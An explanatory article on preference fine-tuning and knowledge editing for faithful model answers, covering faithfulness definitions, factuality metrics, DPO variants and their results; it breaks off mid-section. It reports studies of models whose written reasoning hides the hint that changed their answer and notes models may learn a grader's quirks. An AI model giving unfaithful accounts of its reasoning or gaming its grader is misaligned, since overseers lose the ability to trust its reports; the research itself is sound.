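# Preference Fine-Tuning and Knowledge Editing as Ways to Make Language Model Answers More Faithful

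## What does it mean for a model's answer to be faithful?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and explain decisions. But a model may state something false about the world, misreport a document the user supplied, or give reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

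Two families of methods try to fix this by changing the model itself. Preference fine-tuning compares or scores a model's possible answers and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the better kind of answer more likely. Knowledge editing changes what a model answers about a single fact, such as who runs a company, and aims to leave everything else as it was. Judging whether either method works requires a definition of a faithful answer, and researchers use the word "faithful" in at least three senses.

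### Three senses and a false president

Source faithfulness concerns how a model treats the document or instruction it is given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a model as faithful if it follows its input or openly says where it doesn't. They say a summariser should report a controversial claim as written, and a tool that extracts clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. Many papers call this property context-faithfulness.

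Factuality is about the world. An answer is factual if its claims are true, whatever the document contains.

Reasoning faithfulness concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, usually called a chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful account as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses in one of its prompts.

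These can conflict. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a set of passages with deliberate errors. They started from facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of state, Charles III). They then replaced the object with another of the same type and altered the passage to match. In one passage, the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, who is actually a Bosnian politician.

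Suppose a user gives a model that passage and asks who leads the United States according to it. "Željko Komšić" is faithful to the passage but would be false as a statement about the world, while "Donald Trump" is true but unfaithful. The model can be both faithful and truthful by answering that the passage names Komšić but the actual president is Donald Trump. It can't do this by giving only a name. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics were held in Cape Town and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, *HalluLens* counts that as an error even though it is true.

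Reasoning faithfulness is independent of both. A model might correctly answer "Donald Trump" from memory but falsely write in its reasoning that it found the name in the passage. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured this by adding hints towards a particular answer to 498 multiple-choice questions. Where a hint changed the model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. About 6.7% of the answers in the key for one of the two question sets are wrong, but this doesn't affect the measure, which doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct.

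### When memory and document disagree

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without any document. A knowledge conflict arises when the supplied document contradicts that knowledge, as the Komšić passage does for any model that has learned something about American politics.

Earlier studies appeared to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how the researchers made their documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, so the rest of the text still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages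 written around the false answer.

Jeripity Venkata then ran 450 factual questions with a contradicting sentence in front of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the contradiction came after the models had given their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. These are easy conflicts, since the "document" is one assertive sentence and many of the facts are obscure.

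Longer passages cause more trouble. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from the passage alone, and its accuracy was still about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its own knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. The gap was larger when the model was told to rely on its own knowledge instead. It scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage in view and 33.7% with a plausible wrong one. Whether a model should follow the document therefore depends on what the user asked for, and a model that always does so will fail users who want the truth when the document is wrong.

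In its broad sense, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, which covers failures of both factuality and source faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly divides it into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Bang and colleagues prefer a narrower definition based on what information the model had access to. Under their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date rather than hallucinating if it says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics.

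Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because one includes wrong answers hedged with "I'm not sure, but maybe".

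### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next token better. Most parametric knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions, because a question in a document is often followed by another question.

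In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

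In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training instead of learning from a fixed set. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour answers that scored well. Developers order the training stages differently, and some skip a stage. For a few open families, such as Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, researchers can get a copy of the model from after each stage. Zahraei and colleagues used these copies to trace a change in behaviour to the stage that produced it.

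### Why the answer was wrong

A model can give a wrong answer for different reasons. It may lack the fact, it may have the fact but fail to produce it, or it may be given a document that contains the right answer but answer from memory instead.

The first two look identical to the user, who sees a wrong name either way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished them using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer, either by completing the sentence or by responding to a question inserted there. To test recall, they asked four plain questions without the article, two in the article's direction and two reversed. A model might answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but fail on "Which band played its first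 gig at the Boardwalk club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to reason first. Among smaller models, Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts with 1 billion parameters (weights) and 23% with 27 billion. Most published experiments on preference training and editing use small open models, so missing facts matter more in those experiments than they would in the largest systems.

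Kim and colleagues use a test that takes fewer resources. They rephrase the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produces the right answer, they count the model as having usable knowledge of the fact. If none does, and the model's answers never indicate doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stabilize after about ten rephrasings, but the confabulation rate is only an upper bound, since further rephrasing might have produced the right answer.

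Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on overall performance, which is in some tension with the other study. Both are probably right, because rewording can correct one answer and make another wrong without changing the average.

Knowledge editing suits facts that are missing or out of date. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit as replacing the object in a (subject, relation, object) triple. In its example, (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) becomes (OpenAI, chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki). An editing method then writes the new object into the model's weights or into a memory attached to the model. To make an edit, someone must already know the right answer and know that the model gets it wrong.

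Preference training is a poor way to supply individual facts. It changes which of its possible answers a model gives, so it could in principle bring out facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce, and it could reward sticking to the document. Calderon and colleagues similarly treat missing facts as a matter for pretraining and failed recall as a matter for the stages after it. When a model lacks a fact, preference training can still teach it to decline to answer, though Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents a false statement without adding knowledge.

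Editing can do little about the third cause. Editing a model to place Komšić in the White House would remove its conflict with the passage, but the model would no longer give the true answer to anyone who asked without the passage.

### Scoring a long answer

A one-word answer is easy to mark against a key. A biography of thirty sentences mixes true and false, often within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by splitting each answer into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checking every one against Wikipedia. The score for an answer is its factual precision:

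precision = claims the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The score for a model is the average over the prompts it answered. Refusals drop out.

The kind of faithfulness the score measures depends on the evidence used to check each claim. The claim that Komšić leads the United States fails when checked against Wikipedia but passes when checked against the user's passage. With the passage as evidence, the same procedure tests source faithfulness.

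*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) made two changes. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinion, advice and fiction, and checks each against web search results. It also adds recall, so that an answer with too few supported claims scores lower. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes K as the expected number of correct claims for the subject area, and *VERISCORE* sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models compared. The final score, F1@K, is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

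This example evaluates three answers to "Who was Bobby Moore?" with K set at 4. The first answer makes four claims: that Moore was English, was a footballer, captained the side that won the 1966 World Cup, and played for Liverpool. The last claim is false.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An English footballer who captained the 1966 World Cup winners and played for Liverpool | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
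| A footballer | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | left out | 0 | 0 |

The second answer scores higher on precision, though it tells the reader almost nothing. A model that declined every hard question and gave one safe fact for each easy one would get a perfect FActScore. Min and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

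F1@K closes that loophole but has other weaknesses. It counts all claims equally, so four trivial truths about Moore would earn full marks. VeriScore also marks a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are merely inconclusive. When human annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and the search results were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. Checking is also slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, which take around 100 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a benchmark but a problem in a training run that has to score many thousands of answers.

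Training a model to make only supported claims can also shorten its answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward that gave credit for a long answer only if every claim in it was supported. Each extra claim risked losing that credit, though a small penalty discouraged thin answers. On 100 FActScore prompts, checked by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the share of supported claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. The number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2, partly because the trained model refused about 30% of the questions.

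Multiplying the two figures gives the number of supported claims in an average answer, which fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. In a second run, the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning. The share of claims that were supported rose to 75.7%, with 8.0 claims per answer, or about 6.1 supported claims. Precision improved in both runs, but the number of supported claims increased only in the second.

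## How does preference training reduce false statements?

A model that writes ten biographies of the same person makes different claims each time, and some biographies will contain fewer errors than others. Preference training for factuality uses this variation. Researchers score the answers for accuracy, pair them, and train the model to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. Nobody has to write a correct biography, and the trained model doesn't need to look anything up when it answers.

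### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Scoring the answers for accuracy is the expensive part. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 of them had cost about $2,000, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated the scoring in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had Llama-1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. GPT-3.5 then split every biography and answer into atomic claims.

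Tian and colleagues scored the claims in two ways. One was FActScore, with a small fact-checking model comparing each claim with Wikipedia.

The alternative used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answered the question 20 times. If 18 of the 20 answers were "cello", the claim scored 0.9. This works to the extent that a model's answers vary more when it hasn't learned the fact. A misconception the model has learned thoroughly would score as well as a fact. The score also measures only how well the 20 answers agree with each other, so a biography's claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would get the same 0.9.

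They then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, labeled the one with the higher average score as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs. They fine-tuned the model on the sampled answers and then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. For a single preference pair, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it as

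loss = −log σ( β log [πθ(yw | x) ÷ πref(yw | x)] − β log [πθ(yl | x) ÷ πref(yl | x)] )

and average it over all the pairs in the training set.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt |
| yw, yl | The chosen answer ("winner") and the rejected answer ("loser") |
| πθ(y \| x) | The probability that the model in training gives to answer y |
| πref(y \| x) | The probability that the frozen reference model gives to the same answer |
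| β | A positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference |
| σ | The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| log | The natural logarithm |

The formula comes from the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers look for the model that earns the highest reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference. The known solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the best model, as β log (πθ ÷ πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

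They combined this with a standard assumption about comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the expression inside σ above, usually called the margin, which contains no separate reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −19. (A log-probability of −20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, which isn't unusual for one exact wording among so many possible ones.) The reference is a copy of the model at this point, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The rejected answer's higher starting probability doesn't affect the loss.

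Training then moves the chosen answer to −18 and the rejected one to −23:

margin = 0.1 × (−18 + 20) − 0.1 × (−23 + 19) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

σ(0.6) is about 0.646, and the loss falls to about 0.437.

The size of each training step also depends on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.35 by the end. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have less influence as their margin grows. When they removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

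### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so quite different outcomes can produce the same number.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −19 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises | −18 | −23 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Both fall | −21 | −26 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

In the last row, the chosen answer is only about 37% as likely as it was before training. The margin is still 0.6 because the rejected answer's likelihood fell by a much larger factor.

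Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

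Their analysis attributes this loss of probability to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Training that lowers the probability of "Never" also lowers that of the similar answer "No", and the probability shifts to words that resemble neither. Factuality pairs might be prone to this, since two biographies of one person by the same model can differ in only a few claims. The shift is harmless if the probability goes to a correct paraphrase, but if it goes to another wrong date of birth, the training loss improves without the model becoming more accurate.

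Razin and colleagues got the best results by filtering out the most similar pairs. Another remedy is to add a second term to the loss. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about sound, uses an "anchor" term, −log σ(β log [πθ(yw) ÷ πref(yw)] − δ), with δ set to 0. This term depends only on the chosen answer. In the example above, it is 0.598 when the chosen answer's log-probability rises to −18 and 0.744 when it falls to −21, so the two outcomes no longer have the same total loss.

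### Fewer errors on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues reported that their method cut the error rate, the share of claims that are wrong, by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, Meta's general-purpose chat model. The counts below are averages per answer, as scored by FActScore, for 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

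| Llama-2-7B version | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Share correct | Medical: correct / wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs scored by the model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

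Both headline figures are for the Wikipedia-scored version. They are also somewhat inflated, because the comparison is between a model tuned for these two tasks and a general chat model. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2-chat itself, its biographies went from 74.8% to 83.1% correct and its medical answers from 63.6% to 68.2%, reducing the error rates by about 33% and 13%.

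The SFT row is the fairest baseline for judging DPO's effect. With Wikipedia-scored pairs, wrong claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0 while correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so the drop in errors didn't come just from making fewer claims. Wikipedia was used in training only to rank the model's own answers, which suggests that DPO made the model more likely to state facts it had already stored. With confidence-scored pairs, wrong claims fell just as far, but correct ones also fell slightly, so the gain came from leaving out doubtful claims.

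Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to grade the results, so the model could have learned the metric's quirks. They therefore hired people to check answers from Llama-1-7B against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as measured with FActScore. On medical questions, it rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of about 18 points compared with 27 under FActScore.

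### Ordinary alignment can add false claims

Most preference training rewards answers for following instructions well, rather than for being factual. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* (2024) that this can make a model less accurate. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 53.1% on FActScore with a few example biographies in its prompt. After SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, it scored 44.7%. DPO on pairs chosen for instruction-following lowered this to 42.3%, even though a judge model preferred the DPO version's answers to the SFT version's 72.9% of the time.

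DPO increased the number of correct claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but it increased the number of false ones more, from 26.8 to 35.0. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours long and detailed answers. Meta's chat version of the same model had an even lower score, 33.2%, with 43.6 false claims per biography. On a set of everyday factual questions, though, the same DPO step raised the score from 38.6% to 41.6%.

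In a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Lin and colleagues tested whether training on more accurate answers would reduce false statements. They first gave the model retrieved passages to use in writing biographies of 500 people, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies and tested it, without retrieval, on 183 other people.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct / false claims |
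|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-supported biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-supported biographies preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the better data made the model worse, far more so with DPO than with SFT. The model improved only when it was trained on its own answers, ranked by accuracy.

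The full FLAME method applies this to general training. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") and those that don't ("Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon"). For factual instructions, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written SFT answers with the pretrained model's own, and at the DPO stage they added pairs ranked by factuality. The 70-billion-parameter model then scored 47.9% on biographies instead of 42.3%. Its answers to general instructions were about as good as before, winning 51.2% of comparisons. Its biography score was still below the 53.1% that the pretrained model reached with a few examples and no further training.

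### Why unfamiliar facts might teach guessing

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of how accurate training answers could make a model less accurate. Suppose a training answer gives the birth year of an obscure painter, and nothing in the pretrained model connects that name to that year. Memorising the year would lower the loss on only that example, while learning to give a plausible year for any unfamiliar name would lower it a little on every such example. Kang and colleagues call such a response a "blind guess" and propose that a model falls back on it whenever a question is beyond its knowledge.

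They tested this with Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. For training questions that the model couldn't answer, they made the correct letter B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's answers came closer to an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. In a trivia test, they relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Merely seeing the phrase in training doesn't explain this, because when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave that answer to familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

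Training a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) classed questions as known or unknown by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, ever answered them correctly over many attempts, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the two. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had known most securely. When they continued until it had learned every training example, that fell to 55.8%.

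*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy held steady when the training set contained only known facts.

The blind guess can't fully explain this, because the model had these answers. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, facts about invented people and measured its attention, the weight the network gives to each earlier token. The more unknown facts a training set contained, the less attention the model gave to the person's name when it began its answer, and the more errors it made. A model that gives little weight to the name will answer from the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone.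 Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

This evidence comes mainly from SFT, and Gekhman and colleagues left DPO as an open question. The FLAME pilot suggests that DPO has the same problem, but retrieval-supported answers differ from a model's own in more than their facts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found a similar reversal with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model had a reference document while writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, training lowered its share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. They suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop.

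Their counts support something of that kind. Over the 177 test questions, the model went from writing 937 sentences to writing 2,224, as if it had learned to produce the bulk of a document-based answer without the document. So unfamiliar facts are a plausible cause of the damage under DPO, but the experiments don't separate them from differences in length and style. Answers borrowed from another model, InternLM2-7B, also worked less well than the model's own, at 59.4% against 77.5%. (Preference pairs can also teach a model to follow a document that remains in the prompt, but that is a different goal.)

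### Mask-DPO: training on the right sentences

Biographies usually contain both true and false sentences, whether they are good or bad overall. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so when DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer, it also raises the probability of any false sentences in it. When it lowers the probability of the rejected answer, it also lowers the probability of the true sentences in it.

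Gu and colleagues remove those sentences from the sum. They sample several answers to each question and have ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot hallucinations, label every sentence as correct or not. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest share the rejected one. Then they use the DPO loss with two sums in place of the whole-answer terms:

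loss = −log σ( β Mw − β Ml )

Mw is the sum of log [πθ(s) ÷ πref(s)] over only the correct sentences s in the chosen answer. Ml is the same sum over only the incorrect sentences in the rejected answer. Each sentence's probability still depends on everything before it, including sentences that the mask leaves out.

Suppose that in the earlier example, the chosen answer, which rose by 2, is a three-sentence biography of Bobby Moore. Two sentences are true and rose by 0.8 and 0.7. The third, that Moore played for Liverpool, is false and rose by 0.5. In the rejected answer, which fell by 4, one true sentence fell by 1 and two false ones fell by 1.5 each. Plain DPO counts every sentence, which gives a margin of 0.6. Mask-DPO counts only the true sentences in the chosen answer (1.5) and the false ones in the rejected answer (−3), which gives a margin of 0.45. Making the Liverpool sentence more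 likely no longer lowers the loss, so training does not push the model to do so.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions. With masking, its share of correct sentences on the test questions rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for plain DPO on the same data. But ANAH-v2, which had labelled the training data, also scored these answers. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the model rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% for plain DPO. Masking still helps by that measure, but it adds about 2 points over plain DPO rather than 9.

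The same model's FActScore on biographies, which it hadn't been trained on, rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, largely because it made fewer claims. Wrong claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, and correct ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

The choice of scorer may matter more than the mask. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with Tian and colleagues' method, plain DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore, and it reached 56.8% on the test questions. Plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels scored nearly 12 points higher. Scoring the answers with FActScore gave the same order, but a gap of less than one point.

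### F-DPO: correcting the labels

The people and models that labelled existing large collections of preference pairs often preferred fluent false answers to plain true ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital. An annotator might choose a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", over the single word "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to answer Sydney. The paper's method, F-DPO, corrects such pairs and gives extra weight to pairs whose answers differ in accuracy.

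Chaduvula and colleagues began with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference collection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer h = 0 if it was factual and h = 1 if it was hallucinated, and was told to count anything vague or unverifiable as hallucinated. To add pairs with a clear difference, they also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. If the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. In the final set of 45,000 pairs, only the rejected answer was hallucinated in 20,000, both answers were factual in 15,000, and both were hallucinated in 10,000.

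The loss is

loss = −log σ( β (m − λΔh) )

Here m is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. In the worked example, m is 6. Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's. It equals 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated. Otherwise it equals 0, and the formula is ordinary DPO. The constant λ sets the size of the extra margin, and the main experiments used 100.

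With a margin this large and β at 0.1, the worked example would have a loss of about 9.4 instead of 0.437, and the pair's weight in training would be over 0.999 instead of 0.35. Ordinary DPO reduces a pair's weight once the model ranks it correctly, but F-DPO keeps the weight close to its maximum until m approaches 100. The formula doesn't prevent the model from reaching that margin by making both answers less likely.

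Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models and tested them on held-out prompts from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini, again the judge, scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5, so it isn't comparable with the share of false claims that FActScore measures.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
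| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, which fits what Lin and colleagues had found with ordinary alignment. F-DPO beat standard DPO in all seven and the untrained model in all but Gemma-2-2B. Most of the improvement came from the margin. For Qwen3-8B, swapping mislabelled pairs alone lowered the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%. For Gemma-2-9B, however, swapping alone did slightly better than the full method.

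The weak point is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. The grading instructions were different and more lenient, but a model could still improve its grade by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8.

Some of the factuality grades also seem to reflect whether an answer is harmful rather than whether it is true. One test prompt was a request for help with a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. Some of the fall in "hallucination" may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests, though how much is unknown. On AlpacaEval,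 a separate set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 1.7% before training, and F-DPO raised it to 3.0%.

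## Do the factual gains hold on new topics, and do the answers stay useful?

Tian and colleagues tested their biography-trained model on people it hadn't seen in training, but the task was still to write a biography. Users ask about many other things, so developers want training on one kind of question to improve accuracy on the rest. They also want the more accurate answers to stay useful, which a count of false claims doesn't measure.

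### Training on biographies, testing on other questions

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only on biographies. As in Tian and colleagues' method, they used FActScore to rank biographies of famous people that each model had written, which gave about 2,700 preference pairs per model. They trained each model on its pairs with DPO and with four related algorithms that use different losses (RSO, IPO, KTO and CPO).

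They then tested the models on 44 biographies, 100 open-ended requests (such as one to explain the company Hypermarcas), 946 short questions (such as what languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child), and 986 questions with a false premise. One false-premise question was why Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his prize was for 1921.

The first two columns of scores below are FActScores and the next two are accuracy, all in percent. The rows marked "single facts" belong to a later experiment.

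| Model and training | Biographies | Open-ended | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, before training | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2, DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Llama-2, DPO with single facts | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3, before training | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
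| Llama-3, DPO with single facts | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3, RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3, RSO with single facts | 88.1 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 77.2 |

Biographies improved in most cases, and open-ended answers improved a little. Accuracy on short questions fell for both models under all five algorithms. On prompts with false premises, Llama-2 improved from a low starting point, while Llama-3 got much worse.

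The largest drop Yuan and colleagues report is 8.47 points, in Llama-3's average score under RSO. This average understates the damage on other tasks because it includes the biographies, which improved. On false premises alone, the same model lost over 35 points. When Llama-2 was trained on more biography pairs, its gains on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, while its accuracy on short questions kept falling.

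### Did training change too little or too much?

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. In "under-alignment", training barely changes the model's answers outside the training task. In "over-alignment", the model learns an irrelevant feature of the preferred biographies, such as vague praise, and applies it everywhere.

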